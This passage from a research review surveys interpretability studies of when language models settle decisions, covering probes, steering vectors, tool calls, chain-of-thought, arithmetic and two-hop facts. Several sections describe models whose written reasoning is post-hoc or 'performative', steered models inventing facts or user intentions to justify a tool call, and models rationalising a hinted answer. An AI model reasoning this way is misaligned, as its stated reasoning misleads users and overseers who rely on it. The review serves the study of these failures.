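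| Long telecom support conversations | 70.0% | 36.7% |
| Requests without an action verb | not tested | 93.1% |

In the second row, the researchers rescaled the vector to fit each kind of request. In the support conversations, which ran to thousands of tokens, a random vector of the same length changed at most 1.5% of decisions. So the vector does affect decisions outside the prompts it came from, but the model still made nearly two thirds of the calls in those conversations after the researchers removed the vector. Either the decision there depends on more than this one direction, or the vector was too weak at its original length.

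With a neutral request, the model gave the tool call a probability of 0.85, mainly because the prompt contained a template for such calls. Verbs like "discuss" lowered this to 0.004, while verbs like "write" mostly preserved the tendency to call the tool. When Gong and colleagues switched off the five features that most suppressed the call, the model made it on 25.5% of the "discuss" prompts. The state at the answer position thus begins with a default, and the decision depends largely on whether something overrides it. A true/false prompt could work the same way if its examples or wording favour one answer. A lens would then show that answer well before the model had evaluated the statement.

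Six other models gave similar results, with layers between 25 and 35 and success rates of at least 93.5% for the full patch. But the sweep covered only the verb and the last position, so it doesn't show whether the tokens between them relay the information.

### Errors that are decodable but hard to correct

All of these interventions deal with cases where the model behaves as intended on both prompts. They might also be used to correct mistakes, by finding the right answer inside the model and pushing the output towards it. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tried this with 400 medical messages, of which physicians had classed 144 as hazardous. Qwen2.5-7B wrote a free-text reply to each message, and a keyword search counted 65 hazards as recognised in the replies and 79 as missed. Yet a linear probe separated hazardous from harmless messages with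 an AUROC of 0.982.

The researchers then tried to correct the missed cases. They raised the 20 sparse features most strongly associated with hazards. They also subtracted the average state for missed hazards from the average for detected ones and added the difference to the last token's state at several strengths.

| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected (of 79) | Detected hazards lost (of 65) |
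|---|---|---|
| 20 sparse features, layer 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Direction at layer 22, strength 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Direction at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 | 5 |
| Direction at layer 23, strength 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Direction at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 | 4 |
| Random direction, strength 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Random direction, strength 5 | 3 | 9 |

At low strength, the chosen directions did no better than a random one. At high strength they helped, but the best result left 76% of the missed hazards uncorrected. In a second model, Steerling-8B, which routes its computation through named medical concepts, changing the concepts related to the hazard corrected 17 of 85 misses but made the model miss 25 of the 47 hazards it had detected. Changing random concepts had an effect that was statistically indistinguishable from this.

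Basu and colleagues describe this as a gap of 53 percentage points between the model's knowledge and its behavior. That figure is doubtful. An AUROC measures how well a probe ranks cases, while the 45% detection rate depends on the model's decision threshold, so subtracting one from the other has no clear meaning. The keyword search also missed replies that recommended urgent action in the third person. A better search raised the detection rate to 73%.

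The probe may also have had an easier task than the model. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazards, while 188 of the 256 harmless messages came from real patients. Telling these two sources apart would by itself give an AUROC of about 0.83. The probe scored at least 0.954 in every one of the 28 layers, including the earliest, which suggests that much of its success came from vocabulary and style. Unlike the other probes in this section, it read the average of the states at all input positions, so it shows that the hazard can be decoded somewhere in the prompt, but not that the information reached the position where the model begins its reply.

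Basu and colleagues applied the logit lens at the last position, and words such as "911" and "emergency" never ranked near the top. Even for detected hazards, the average rank of these words in the final layer was about 13,000 out of 152,000. They infer that the model represents hazards in a distributed form. A simpler explanation is that a free-text reply rarely starts with any of these words, so the state that produces its first token need not rank them highly.

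Even if the probe's score is inflated, the failure to correct the errors remains. Differences from the tool-call result may explain it. The decision to call a tool takes a single token, and Gong and colleagues derived their vector from prompts on which that token reliably changed. A warning about a drug interaction can come anywhere in a reply of up to 300 tokens, and the model may miss it for different reasons in different cases, so one direction may not correct them all. A true/false question resembles the tool call in its output, but a wrong verdict may, like a missed hazard, have many possible causes. Pushing the answer position towards "True" would change the model's answer without correcting the faulty comparison that led to it.

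## Decisions readable before written reasoning starts

Suppose the Chicago prompt ended with "Is this true? Let's think step by step:". The final colon would no longer be the answer position, because the model's next token might be "Chicago", the first word of its reasoning, and the verdict may come a hundred tokens later. Like the full stop discussed earlier, the colon can hold a verdict that later positions read, but the model doesn't need one there to predict the next token.

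### Yes or no before the first step

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained probes at the colon of "Let's think step by step:" to predict the answer the model would give after reasoning. They used five instruction-tuned models (two Gemma 2 and three Qwen 2.5) and four kinds of yes/no question. In Anachronisms, the question is whether a sentence mixes historical periods, for example by putting an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima. In Logical Deduction, it is whether a claim about the order of three objects fits a description. The other two kinds are about whether an action is socially acceptable and whether a sentence about sport is plausible. The options (A) and (B) appeared in random order, so the probe had to predict "yes" or "no" rather than a letter.

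Cox and colleagues' probe, like Marks and Tegmark's mass-mean probe, is a difference of averages. It is the difference between the average state before "yes" answers and the average state before "no" answers to 500 questions. They tested it on 500 other questions using AUC (also called AUROC), which here is the probability that a random question the model went on to answer with "yes" gets a higher score than a random "no" question.

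The AUC was above 0.9 in 14 of the 20 model-task combinations. The table shows two of the five models. Its last column comes from a separate test, in which the researchers took 50 correct responses per combination, replaced the written reasoning with "..." and let the model answer.

| Model and task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | AUC before reasoning | Answers changed by removing the reasoning |
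|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, Anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 | 2% |
| Gemma 2 9B, Logical Deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 | 20% |
| Gemma 2 9B, social norms | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 | 0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, sport | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 | 52% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Anachronisms | 77.6% | 67.2% | 0.988 | 14% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Logical Deduction | 64.2% | 67.6% | 0.707 | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, social norms | 85.8% | 85.4% | 0.993 | 2% |
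| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, sport | 66.4% | 74.2% | 0.808 | 32% |

The small Qwen model's result on Anachronisms rules out the explanation that the probe only detects the correct answer. The model got about a third of these questions wrong after reasoning. If the questions were evenly split between "yes" and "no", a probe that detected only the correct answer, even perfectly, would reach an AUC of at most about 0.8. The actual AUC was 0.988, so the state at the colon also predicts the model's mistakes.

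The result for Gemma 2 9B on sport shows that a readable answer need not be the one the model would give immediately. The probe predicted the final answer with an AUC of 0.956, but half of the answers changed when dots replaced the reasoning. The dots may have confused the model, though its accuracy was also 11 points lower when it answered directly. Cox and colleagues expected the probes to do worse where reasoning helps more, and across the four tasks they did. On Logical Deduction, however, Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning of the five models and also had the highest AUC.

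A model can still change an answer that it could have given immediately. When the researchers replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning that contained a small error and implied the opposite answer, every model changed more than half of its answers on Anachronisms, where the probes had done extremely well. The state at the colon may predict the answer so well partly because the model's own reasoning usually supports the answer already readable there.

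### Steering the answer

To test whether the probe direction affects the answer, Cox and colleagues added multiples of it to the model's states during generation, at every position after the prompt, in the layer where the probe had worked best. They used only questions the model had answered correctly, so each flipped answer was a new error. As a control, they added random vectors of the same length at right angles to the probe direction.

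The probe direction often flipped the answer, and did so more often than the random vectors for every model and task. The gap was widest in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, mainly because these larger models were less sensitive to random vectors. Strong random vectors tended to flip about half of the answers, as one would expect if the model were picking one of two options at random, regardless of the question.

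The researchers had another model, GPT-5-mini, classify the reasoning behind the flipped answers. They were interested in two failures:

- In *confabulation*, the model states something false that supports the new answer. In one response about Lionel Messi, the steered model wrote that he is a basketball player and then called the sentence plausible.
- In *non-entailment*, the reasoning is true but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. One steered model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit, and then answered that the statement "Limes is the cheapest" was implausible.

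GPT-5-mini classified a sample of 200 responses twice. In the first pass, it labeled 47 as confabulation (false premises), 40 as non-entailment (a conclusion that didn't follow) and 108 as having both faults. Responses with both faults became more common as the steering got stronger, so part of the effect is probably general damage to the model's reasoning.

Cox and colleagues argue from the non-entailment cases that the answer can bypass the written reasoning. But they also steered the tokens in which the model states its answer, so, as they acknowledge, the vector may just have made "No" more likely at that point. Steering also began only after the prompt, so it did not change the keys and values at the colon. The experiment therefore shows that the direction can influence the answer, but not that later positions get the answer from the colon. One could test this by replacing only the state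 at the colon with the state from a question that has the opposite answer.

### Tool calls in reasoning models

Cox and colleagues repeated the experiments on GPT-OSS 20B, which, unlike these five models, was trained specifically to reason at length before answering. The AUC exceeded 0.9 only on Anachronisms, and steering had hardly any more effect than random vectors did. They suspect that such models do more of their deciding during the written reasoning.

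Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found a stronger early signal in two other reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. Like Gong and colleagues, they studied the decision whether to call a tool, but their models reasoned before deciding. The requests came from the When2Call and BFCL benchmarks. They trained separate probes at the last position before the reasoning, at its first token, at several points between 5% and 75% of the way through, and at its end.

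At the last position before the reasoning, the best probes had an AUROC above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.90 in the fourth. AUROC dropped noticeably about 5% of the way into the reasoning, recovered later and was close to 1 at the end. The decision the probe read before the reasoning matched the one at the end in more than 80% of cases.

The model may have kept its decision throughout the drop. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained two kinds of probe to predict DeepSeek-R1's final answers to multiple-choice questions from any point in its reasoning. A linear probe on a single token was right 31.9% of the time, little better than chance with four options. An attention probe, which can weigh all tokens up to that point, was right 88.0% of the time. Apparently only some tokens hold the answer in readable form. The model's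 own attention can also reach back to those tokens, so the model may still have access to its decision at a token where a probe can't easily read it.

Esakkiraja and colleagues then steered the models by adding the average difference between the states before calls and the states before non-calls. Unlike Cox and colleagues, they added it to the states for the prompt as well as for the generated text. The table shows the share of decisions that changed at the highest steering strength, out of 100 requests in each direction.

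| Model | Benchmark | Calls prevented | Calls caused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, with reasoning | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, without reasoning | When2Call | 18% | 29% |
| Qwen3-4B, with reasoning | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B, without reasoning | BFCL | 20% | 27% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, with reasoning | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, with reasoning | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

Steering with a control direction of similar size, which separates True from False in an unrelated logic task, changed none of the decisions. This suggests that a large perturbation alone is not enough to change them.

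Qwen3-4B resisted steering less well with written reasoning than without it, which suggests that the reasoning did not serve as an independent check. This is possibly because the vector acts on every token, so a longer response gives it more opportunities to affect the decision. The reasoning also tended to change to fit the new decision. In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. The unsteered model explained that it couldn't play music, while the steered one decided that setting the volume to 100 was the correct action. Two other models, acting as judges, agreed on the type of change in 58 of the cases in which steering made Qwen3-4B call a tool on When2Call. In 53 of these, they found that the model had invented facts, default values or user intentions to justify the call.

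### Easy questions, hard questions and changes of mind

How early a model settles on an answer depends partly on how hard the question is for it. Boppana and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B on MMLU-Redux, where most questions require recall, and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. At each step of the reasoning, they tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways: using the attention probe, cutting the reasoning short and forcing the model to answer, and asking another language model which answer the text so far suggested.

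On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answer were often correct from the start, well before the text revealed the answer. The researchers call the reasoning that follows "performative". On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually. The researchers measured how differently the accuracy of the probe and of the text reader changed during the reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the contrast between the benchmarks is much weaker there.

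The probe was trained on MMLU questions, so it may have been worse at reading early answers to GPQA questions. But forcing the model to answer, which requires no training, gave the same contrast. Using a smaller model had a similar effect to asking harder questions. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the probe's accuracy on MMLU-Redux started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. In the full model, probes could predict the answer better than chance even at positions within the question.

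Two of DeepSeek-R1's responses illustrate the difference. Asked what "New World Order" meant, the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The probe's confidence in one option was above 90% before the reasoning began and stayed there. On a question about Python 3, the probe first predicted an answer that follows the older Python 2 syntax, and its confidence rose to 90%. At step 38, the model began discussing the difference between the two versions, and both its text and the probe's prediction changed to another answer.

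Such changes of mind are at least partly genuine. In 215 of 522 MMLU responses, the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90% throughout. Phrases that signal a change of course, such as "wait", appeared less than half as often per step in these responses as in the others. However, the phrases didn't reliably coincide with shifts in the probe's prediction.

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found later commitment on mathematics, logic and science questions. They cut the reasoning after each sentence and made the model answer. The answer usually settled at a particular sentence, which they call the commitment boundary. On average, this came 13% to 23% of the way through the reasoning in Gemma 4 26B and 43% to 68% in GPT-OSS 20B, depending on the dataset. They conclude that the timing depends more on the model family than on the difficulty of the task.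 Their results don't contradict early commitment on easy questions, because they excluded every response in which the model could already answer correctly without reasoning.

### Predicting whether the answer will be right

Before it answers, a model may also hold information about whether its answer will be correct. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) read the state at the last token of a question in six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used the trivia collection TriviaQA to find the average difference between the states for questions the model went on to answer correctly and those it got wrong, then applied this direction to other subjects.

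They compared it with a classifier that predicts success from a separate OpenAI model's numerical representation of the question's text. They also compared it with the confidence that the tested model stated when asked. The table gives the AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Questions | Direction in the hidden state | Question text only | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.826 | 0.759 | 0.580 |
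| Countries of cities | 0.880 | 0.672 | 0.694 |
| Birth years | 0.708 | 0.583 | 0.594 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.770 | 0.568 | 0.665 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.835 | 0.449 | 0.913 |
| Word problems (GSM8K) | 0.499 | 0.573 | 0.598 |

In the five other models, the text classifier did slightly better than the direction on TriviaQA itself but usually worse on new subjects. So the hidden state contains information about the model's chances of answering correctly that the text classifier didn't capture. The direction was useless for GSM8K's math word problems. Probes trained on GSM8K did reasonably well, which suggests that success at word problems can also be read from the hidden state, but along a different direction.

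This direction seems to measure something like familiarity. In Mistral 7B, the correct birth years with the highest scores included those of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, while questions that a model answered with "I don't know" clustered at the low end. A model could produce such a signal without having worked out the answer. For a true/false question, the signal also wouldn't show which answer the model will give, since a model can be equally likely to judge a true and a false statement about Chicago correctly.

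*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that a model's states before the answer begins predict how difficult humans find a question better than they predict how often the model succeeds. The rank correlations were 0.83 to 0.87 for human difficulty and 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's success rate. Predictions of success also became less accurate as GPT-OSS reasoned for longer, as one would expect if the outcome depends partly on steps the model has not yet written.

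### What else the probes could be reading

A probe may predict a decision from features of the question rather than from the model's processing of it. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) recommends training a second classifier on features of the prompt, such as its length, topic and keywords. Only the amount by which the probe beats this classifier counts as evidence of information inside the model. This control would be especially useful for the tool calls, because a classifier trained only on prompt features might predict many of those decisions. In When2Call, the list of available tools is sometimes empty, and the BFCL test combines one dataset where the tools fit the request with another where they don't.

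Difficulty mainly confounds predictions of correctness. In a task where models had to write logical conclusions, *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that four simple measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, predicted success on new material better than any probe on the state before the answer. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that leaving difficulty out of the comparison made a probe's advantage look about three times as large. On a logic task, that paper's probe still distinguished right from wrong attempts at the same question, which difficulty cannot explain, but it read states from after the model had begun to write. The state at the last prompt token is the same for every attempt, so no probe there could distinguish them.

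Difficulty alone doesn't explain how Cox and colleagues could predict "yes" or "no", unless a model falls back on one of the two when it is unsure. A constant preference for "yes" cannot explain it either, because it would raise the probe's scores for all questions equally and leave the AUC at 0.5. The random order of the options rules out a preference for (A) or (B). A bias that varies with the prompt could still explain it. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint favouring one option. Before the model wrote anything, probes could predict whether it would follow the hint and rationalise its choice, about as well as another language model that read the entire reasoning.

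The steering controls, which used random or unrelated vectors, rule out the possibility that any large disturbance would change the answer as often. They don't rule out a bias toward one answer, because a vector that made "yes" more likely on every question would also flip answers. Boppana and colleagues also trained the attention probe on random labels, and its accuracy fell to 28.2%. This rules out the possibility that the probe was powerful enough to work out the answers itself.

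None of these controls distinguishes a leaning from a settled decision. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 responses. Jo used a second language model, trained to answer questions about hidden states, to interpret the state just before the recommendation. The second model answered "walk" for 10 of 16 responses that recommended walking, but also for 5 of 6 that recommended driving. On unrelated text, it answered "walk" only 4 times out of 23. The samples are very small and come from a single question. Nine of the ten correct recommendations came after long reasoning, and Jo suggests that the model defaults to walking but long reasoning occasionally overrides this.

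## Mental arithmetic done at the last token

In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) found that Meta's Llama-3-8B still solved nearly all sums like "42 + 20 + 15 =" when only the last position could combine the numbers. The model can therefore solve such sums without adding 42 and 20 when it reaches the 20 and storing 62 at that position. This is the strongest evidence against useful computation at earlier positions, though it comes from sums rather than true/false questions.

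### Averaging and peeking

Each prompt contains two or three numbers from 0 to 100, and the model has to give the result as the next token, without writing out any steps. Llama-3's tokenizer has a single token for each of these numbers and for each possible result. In the three-number prompts, the last token is a space after the equals sign.

Mamidanna and colleagues restricted the model with two operations. The one for the early layers is context-aware mean ablation (CAMA). After the first $L_{\text{wait}}$ layers, it replaces the state at each position $t$ with an average over many prompts $x'$ of the same form, which have the same token $x_t$ at that position but random numbers elsewhere:

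$$\tilde h_t^{L_{\text{wait}}} = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim P(x \mid x_t)}\left[h_t^{L_{\text{wait}}}(x')\right]$$

In the example, the state at "20" becomes its average over "7 + 20", "88 + 20" and so on. This average can still reflect the value 20 and its place in the sum, but not the 42. The operation doesn't change the state at "42", because the causal mask already hides the other numbers from that position. At the last position, the average is over problems in which all three numbers vary, so it reflects the type of task but not the particular problem.

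Attention-based peeking (ABP) restricts attention in the remaining layers. Every position except the last can attend only to itself and to the special token that opens the prompt. ABP keeps the opening token visible because removing attention to it ruins the model's performance. The last position can attend to all positions for $L_{\text{transfer}}$ layers, and after that only to itself and the opening token. The connections that remain form the All-for-One subgraph.

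To measure how well the subgraph works, they used its faithfulness:

$$\text{faith}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[\,s(x) = y \mid m(x) = y\,\right]$$

Here $m$ is the full model, $s$ the subgraph, $x$ a prompt and $y$ its correct answer. If the full model solves 200 problems and the subgraph solves 190 of those, faithfulness is 0.95, regardless of how the subgraph does on problems that the full model gets wrong.

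### Fifteen layers of waiting, two of transfer

On A+B+C, faithfulness stayed high with up to 15 of Llama-3-8B's 32 layers waiting and collapsed with 16. With 15 layers waiting, the last position needed access to the other positions in only two layers, 15 and 16 (counting from zero), and faithfulness was 0.995. The table shows how the same subgraph did on other tasks and in Llama-3.1-8B.

| Task | Llama-3-8B, full model's accuracy | Llama-3-8B, faithfulness | Llama-3.1-8B, full model's accuracy | Llama-3.1-8B, faithfulness |
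|---|---|---|---|---|
| A+B+C | 0.994 | 0.995 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| A+B−C | 0.932 | 0.944 | 0.956 | 0.974 |
| A−B+C | 0.296 | 0.312 | 0.977 | 0.967 |
| A−B−C | 0.748 | 0.995 | 0.956 | 0.983 |
| A+B | 0.962 | 0.854 | 0.953 | 0.771 |
| A−B | 0.899 | 0.987 | 0.518 | 0.889 |
| A×B | 0.937 | 0.710 | 0.737 | 0.503 |
| A÷B | 0.966 | 0.887 | 0.814 | 0.779 |

The subgraph cannot compute 62 at the position of the 20, because averaging removes the 42 from that position and the restriction on attention keeps information about the 42 from reaching it later. The same holds for every other position before the last. The results therefore show that Llama does not have to compute A+B at B's position and store it there for later.

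The weaker results limit this conclusion. The low score on A−B+C may mean little, because the full Llama-3-8B rarely solves these problems and may have no consistent method for them. But on multiplication, the subgraph fails on about half of the problems that the full Llama-3.1-8B can solve, so it leaves out something that matters for multiplication. Two older models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J-6B, needed seven or eight transfer layers, but faithfulness on two-number problems was still only 0.44 to 0.79. The method also requires each number to be one token, which excludes models such as Qwen and Gemma that split numbers into digits.

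Mamidanna and colleagues suspect that next-token training makes each position use most of its capacity for its own prediction, leaving little for intermediate results. But the artificial task in the first section showed that training can lead a model to compute intermediate results early when they are reliably useful later. This is often not the case in arithmetic. After "42 + 20", for example, "× 3" might come next, which would make 62 useless.

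### What the other positions still do

The early layers still do some computation during the waiting stage. Mamidanna and colleagues tried four other ways of isolating the tokens there, such as letting each one attend only to itself and the opening token, or averaging over random text. Faithfulness fell to zero with all four. These methods remove the context that marks the tokens as parts of a sum, while CAMA keeps it, along with anything the model computes from a single number, such as its size or last digit. So the model may still need to process each number separately during this stage, even if it doesn't have to combine the numbers yet.

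The subgraph also works on some verbal prompts but fails on others. Faithfulness was 1.000 for "The sum of A and B is" but 0.005 for "John has A cookies. Jane has B cookies. Together they have", although the full model solved over 99% of both. On a short Python program, faithfulness was 0.001. Mamidanna and colleagues conclude that the prompts on which the subgraph fails need additional components for understanding language or code.

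The wording is the same in every cookie prompt, so averaging preserves whatever the model derives from the wording alone and removes only the information a position holds about numbers elsewhere in the prompt. A more specific explanation may therefore be that the model normally copies each number to "cookies" or to the full stop, or that it has to move information from the numbers to the last position in more than two layers. The statement about Chicago is also an ordinary sentence, so the success on "A+B+C=" may not carry over to it.

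### A sufficient route and the route the model takes

The subgraph shows that one route is enough to produce the answer, but not that the intact model uses it. The model might normally use a stored 62 and fall back on the separate numbers when the 62 is missing, much as backup heads compensate for disabled ones.

Mamidanna and colleagues blocked the last position's attention to the other positions in one layer at a time of an otherwise intact Llama-3-8B. Performance fell sharply on every task when they blocked layer 15, and on all but two when they blocked layer 16. They also removed the 64 attention heads in these two layers one by one, always choosing the head that mattered least. On A+B+C, accuracy was still 98.8% after 59 removals. Three of the five remaining heads attend from the last position to the first, second and third number respectively. The position of the first number, 42, comes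 before the 20 and so cannot hold their sum, which means that a model relying on a stored 62 would have little use for the head that attends to it.

Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, found a similar boundary by patching the intact model on sums of two numbers. Up to layer 16, replacing the states at all positions except the last with those from another problem made the model output that problem's sum about 99% of the time, while replacing only the last state never did. From layer 17 on, the results reversed. Switching off attention from layer 18 on left accuracy at 99.9% or more, but starting one layer earlier reduced it to almost zero. Yan counts layers from one, so this boundary is within about a layer of the two transfer layers.

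This confirms when the last position takes over but doesn't show what it receives. The position of the second number can attend to the first, so it could already hold their sum. Yan replaced all the earlier positions together, so the experiment can't distinguish a stored sum from two separate numbers. A more direct test would take the state at "20" in "52 + 20 + 15" and insert it at the same position in "42 + 20 + 15". If the model uses a sum stored there, its answer should move from 77 towards 87.

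To compute everything at the last position, a model has to move every number there, and some models don't. In *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) tested GPT-NeoX-20B, an older model, on problems with three numbers, and it solved at most 12% of them. They applied the logit lens after each attention step at the last position. In 62% of the problems, at least two of the three numbers never ranked first at any layer. They suggest that missing numbers may explain the failures, though the numbers may have been present in a form the lens can't read.

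Models may still compute intermediate results. Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues (2025) studied expressions such as "2 + 3 * 3", where the intermediate result is 9, in *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models*. In 63.6% of the 4,401 problems that Llama-3.2-3B solved, the intermediate result became the logit lens's top token somewhere between layers 16 and 27. The paper doesn't clearly state at which token position this happened. If it was the last, the finding fits the All-for-One subgraph, which leaves about half of the network for calculating there. The expressions use single-digit numbers, so some of the matches may be coincidences.

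Other networks keep partial results at tokens other than the last. *Compositional Processing Emerges in Neural Networks Solving Math Problems* (2021) found them at the operators in small transformers trained on mathematics. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) found them in much larger models, at filler tokens placed after the question. In a causal model, however, the plus sign in "42 + 20" cannot hold 62, because the 20 comes after it.

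### Facts that take two steps

For some factual questions, an earlier position does appear to complete a reasoning step. To continue "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model can first identify the performer as John Lennon and then retrieve the fact that his spouse was Yoko Ono. Lennon is called the bridge entity because he links the two facts. Unlike the value of 42, his name isn't in the prompt, so the model has to get it from its weights.

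Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for Lennon and Ono with Patchscopes, which inserts a hidden state into a separate prompt and has the model describe what the state represents. When the models answered correctly, Lennon typically appeared at "Imagine" in earlier layers than Ono did at the last position.

| Model (layers) | Bridge entity found at the earlier position | Mean layer | Answer found at the last position | Mean layer |
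|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 13B (40) | 49% | 7.7 | 71% | 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B (32) | 46% | 8.9 | 74% | 13.5 |
| LLaMA 3 70B (80) | 63% | 27.1 | 86% | 30.7 |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 73% | 5.0 | 77% | 13.5 |

Attention knockout and two decoding methods detected important information passing from "Imagine" to the last position in 78% to 97% of these questions, mostly in the middle layers. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes the same order. The bridge entity becomes highly probable at an earlier position by layer 5, and the answer becomes more probable at a later position only after that.

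However, a model might represent Lennon whenever it reads "Imagine", regardless of the question. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) tested for this with phrases such as "the singer of 'Superstition'", which refers to Stevie Wonder. The study used the logit lens at the last token of the phrase to measure how probable the first token of his name was. In LLaMA-2-7B, the name was more probable with the right song than with another song in up to 71% of cases. It was more probable with "the singer of" than with a different relation, such as "a plagiarist of", in up to 63%. Chance is 50%, so the state at that token depends moderately on both the song and the relation.

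Yang and colleagues then altered the state to make the bridge entity more probable. In 60% of cases, this brought the model's final output closer to its output for the direct question about Stevie Wonder's mother. Both steps succeeded in about 40% of cases, compared with 25% expected by chance. For some types of question, both succeeded in more than 80% of cases, so models seem to use this process much more for some facts than for others.

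The route can also fail because the first fact arrives too late. Biran and colleagues took questions that a model got wrong even though it answered correctly about each fact separately. They copied a state from a later layer back into an earlier layer at the same position, which gives the model more layers to finish the computation. This corrected 32% to 66% of these questions, counting a question as corrected if any pair of layers produced the right answer. A practical method might correct fewer.

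Two-step reasoning is unreliable even when the prompt supplies the facts. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that most models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens, stayed near chance when they had to follow one link to a person and then give that person's birth year. Having the facts earlier in the prompt therefore doesn't ensure that a model will work out the first step before it answers.

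### Which pattern a verdict on a fact should follow

Judging "The city of Chicago is in Canada" involves retrieving Chicago's country and comparing it with Canada. The retrieval should resemble the first step of a two-hop question, because all the information required for it is available at the token "Chicago".

It is harder to predict where the comparison happens. It could be at the colon, like the addition in the All-for-One subgraph, or at the end of the statement. Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) provide the closest evidence in *The Validation Gap*. They asked four small models whether worked solutions were valid, including one that reads "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 16 apples." Most of the connections that influenced the verdict were in the middle layers at the position of the final number, here 16, and only a few were in higher layers at the last position. So in this case an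 earlier position contributes to a valid-or-invalid verdict, even though the subject is arithmetic.

The models mostly check whether the two stated numbers match, without using the correct sum. When a solution gave 16 as the sum of 5 + 8 in both places, Qwen-2.5-1.5B judged only 12% of the test pairs correctly, where each pair has one faulty solution and one correct one. All four models could work out 5 + 8 when asked, but a probe could read the correct sum only in the higher layers, after the check. When Bertolazzi and colleagues added a state from layer 22 to a state in layer 1, Qwen detected far more of these errors.

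This timing problem should affect recalled facts less. If the model retrieves "United States" at "Chicago" in the early layers, the country is available by the time the middle layers process "Canada" and the full stop. Most plausibly, then, the model retrieves the country at the city's name, compares the two countries at the end of the statement and chooses a word at the colon. This fits Marks and Tegmark's patching results, in which the end of the statement influenced the verdict up to layer 15 of 40. It differs from the logic puzzles, where most of the circuit became active only after the question.

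Results on recall may not fully apply to verification. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, searched for the attention heads and neurons that a model needs for one fact in one type of task, such as verifying a statement, answering an open question or combining two facts. For facts about official languages in OLMo-2-7B, switching these components off lowered accuracy on the chosen fact by 29% to 89% in the chosen task, but by at most 8% in other tasks. The search favoured components that leave other tasks unaffected, so the separation may be less complete in normal use. Still, a model that retrieves Chicago's country to answer one question may rely on different components to judge a statement about it.

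Mamidanna and colleagues' method could test the predicted pattern. Averaging the states from "Canada" onwards over statements about other cities would remove the comparison but leave the state at "Chicago" unchanged. The experimenter would then let only the colon attend to the other positions. If the model still answered FALSE, it could make the comparison at the colon. If it failed, the experimenter would have to try more transfer layers before concluding that the model needs the end of the statement, since two layers may be too few for an ordinary sentence.

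## What extra tokens can compute in principle

The words "This statement is" could follow any statement, so they add no more information about Chicago than a row of dots would. Either the words or the dots can affect the model's true/false decision only through the computation the model runs at their positions.

### More width, the same depth

A model with 32 layers and a 20-token prompt has 20 × 32 = 640 hidden states, one per layer at each position. Adding 100 filler tokens before the answer position raises this to 120 × 32 = 3,840, which gives the model six times as many places to store and combine information. This extra width is room for parallel work, but it doesn't add depth. The longest chain of dependent steps is still 32 layers, for the reason given in the first section.

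Dots are also limited because they all enter the network as the same vector. The model can use them for different computations only by relying on their positions.

A written reasoning step avoids the depth limit because the model feeds its result back in as input. Suppose the model writes "Chicago is in the United States" before its verdict. It chooses "United" from a state that has passed through all 32 layers. The token then enters at the first layer, and another 32 layers can build on it. After 100 written tokens, the longest chain is 101 × 32 = 3,232 layers. Each token carries at most about 17 bits, because it comes from a vocabulary of 128,000. A dot that the model generates itself also enters at the first layer, but it passes on no result because it is the same dot whatever the final state contained.

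Width may still help with a problem that has several steps. If a model needs twelve layers to find a fact at one position but only eight when it divides the search among several, dividing the search leaves four more layers for the next step. This might help models answer some of the two-hop questions they got wrong because they found the first fact in too late a layer to use it for the second step.

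### Small models trained with dots

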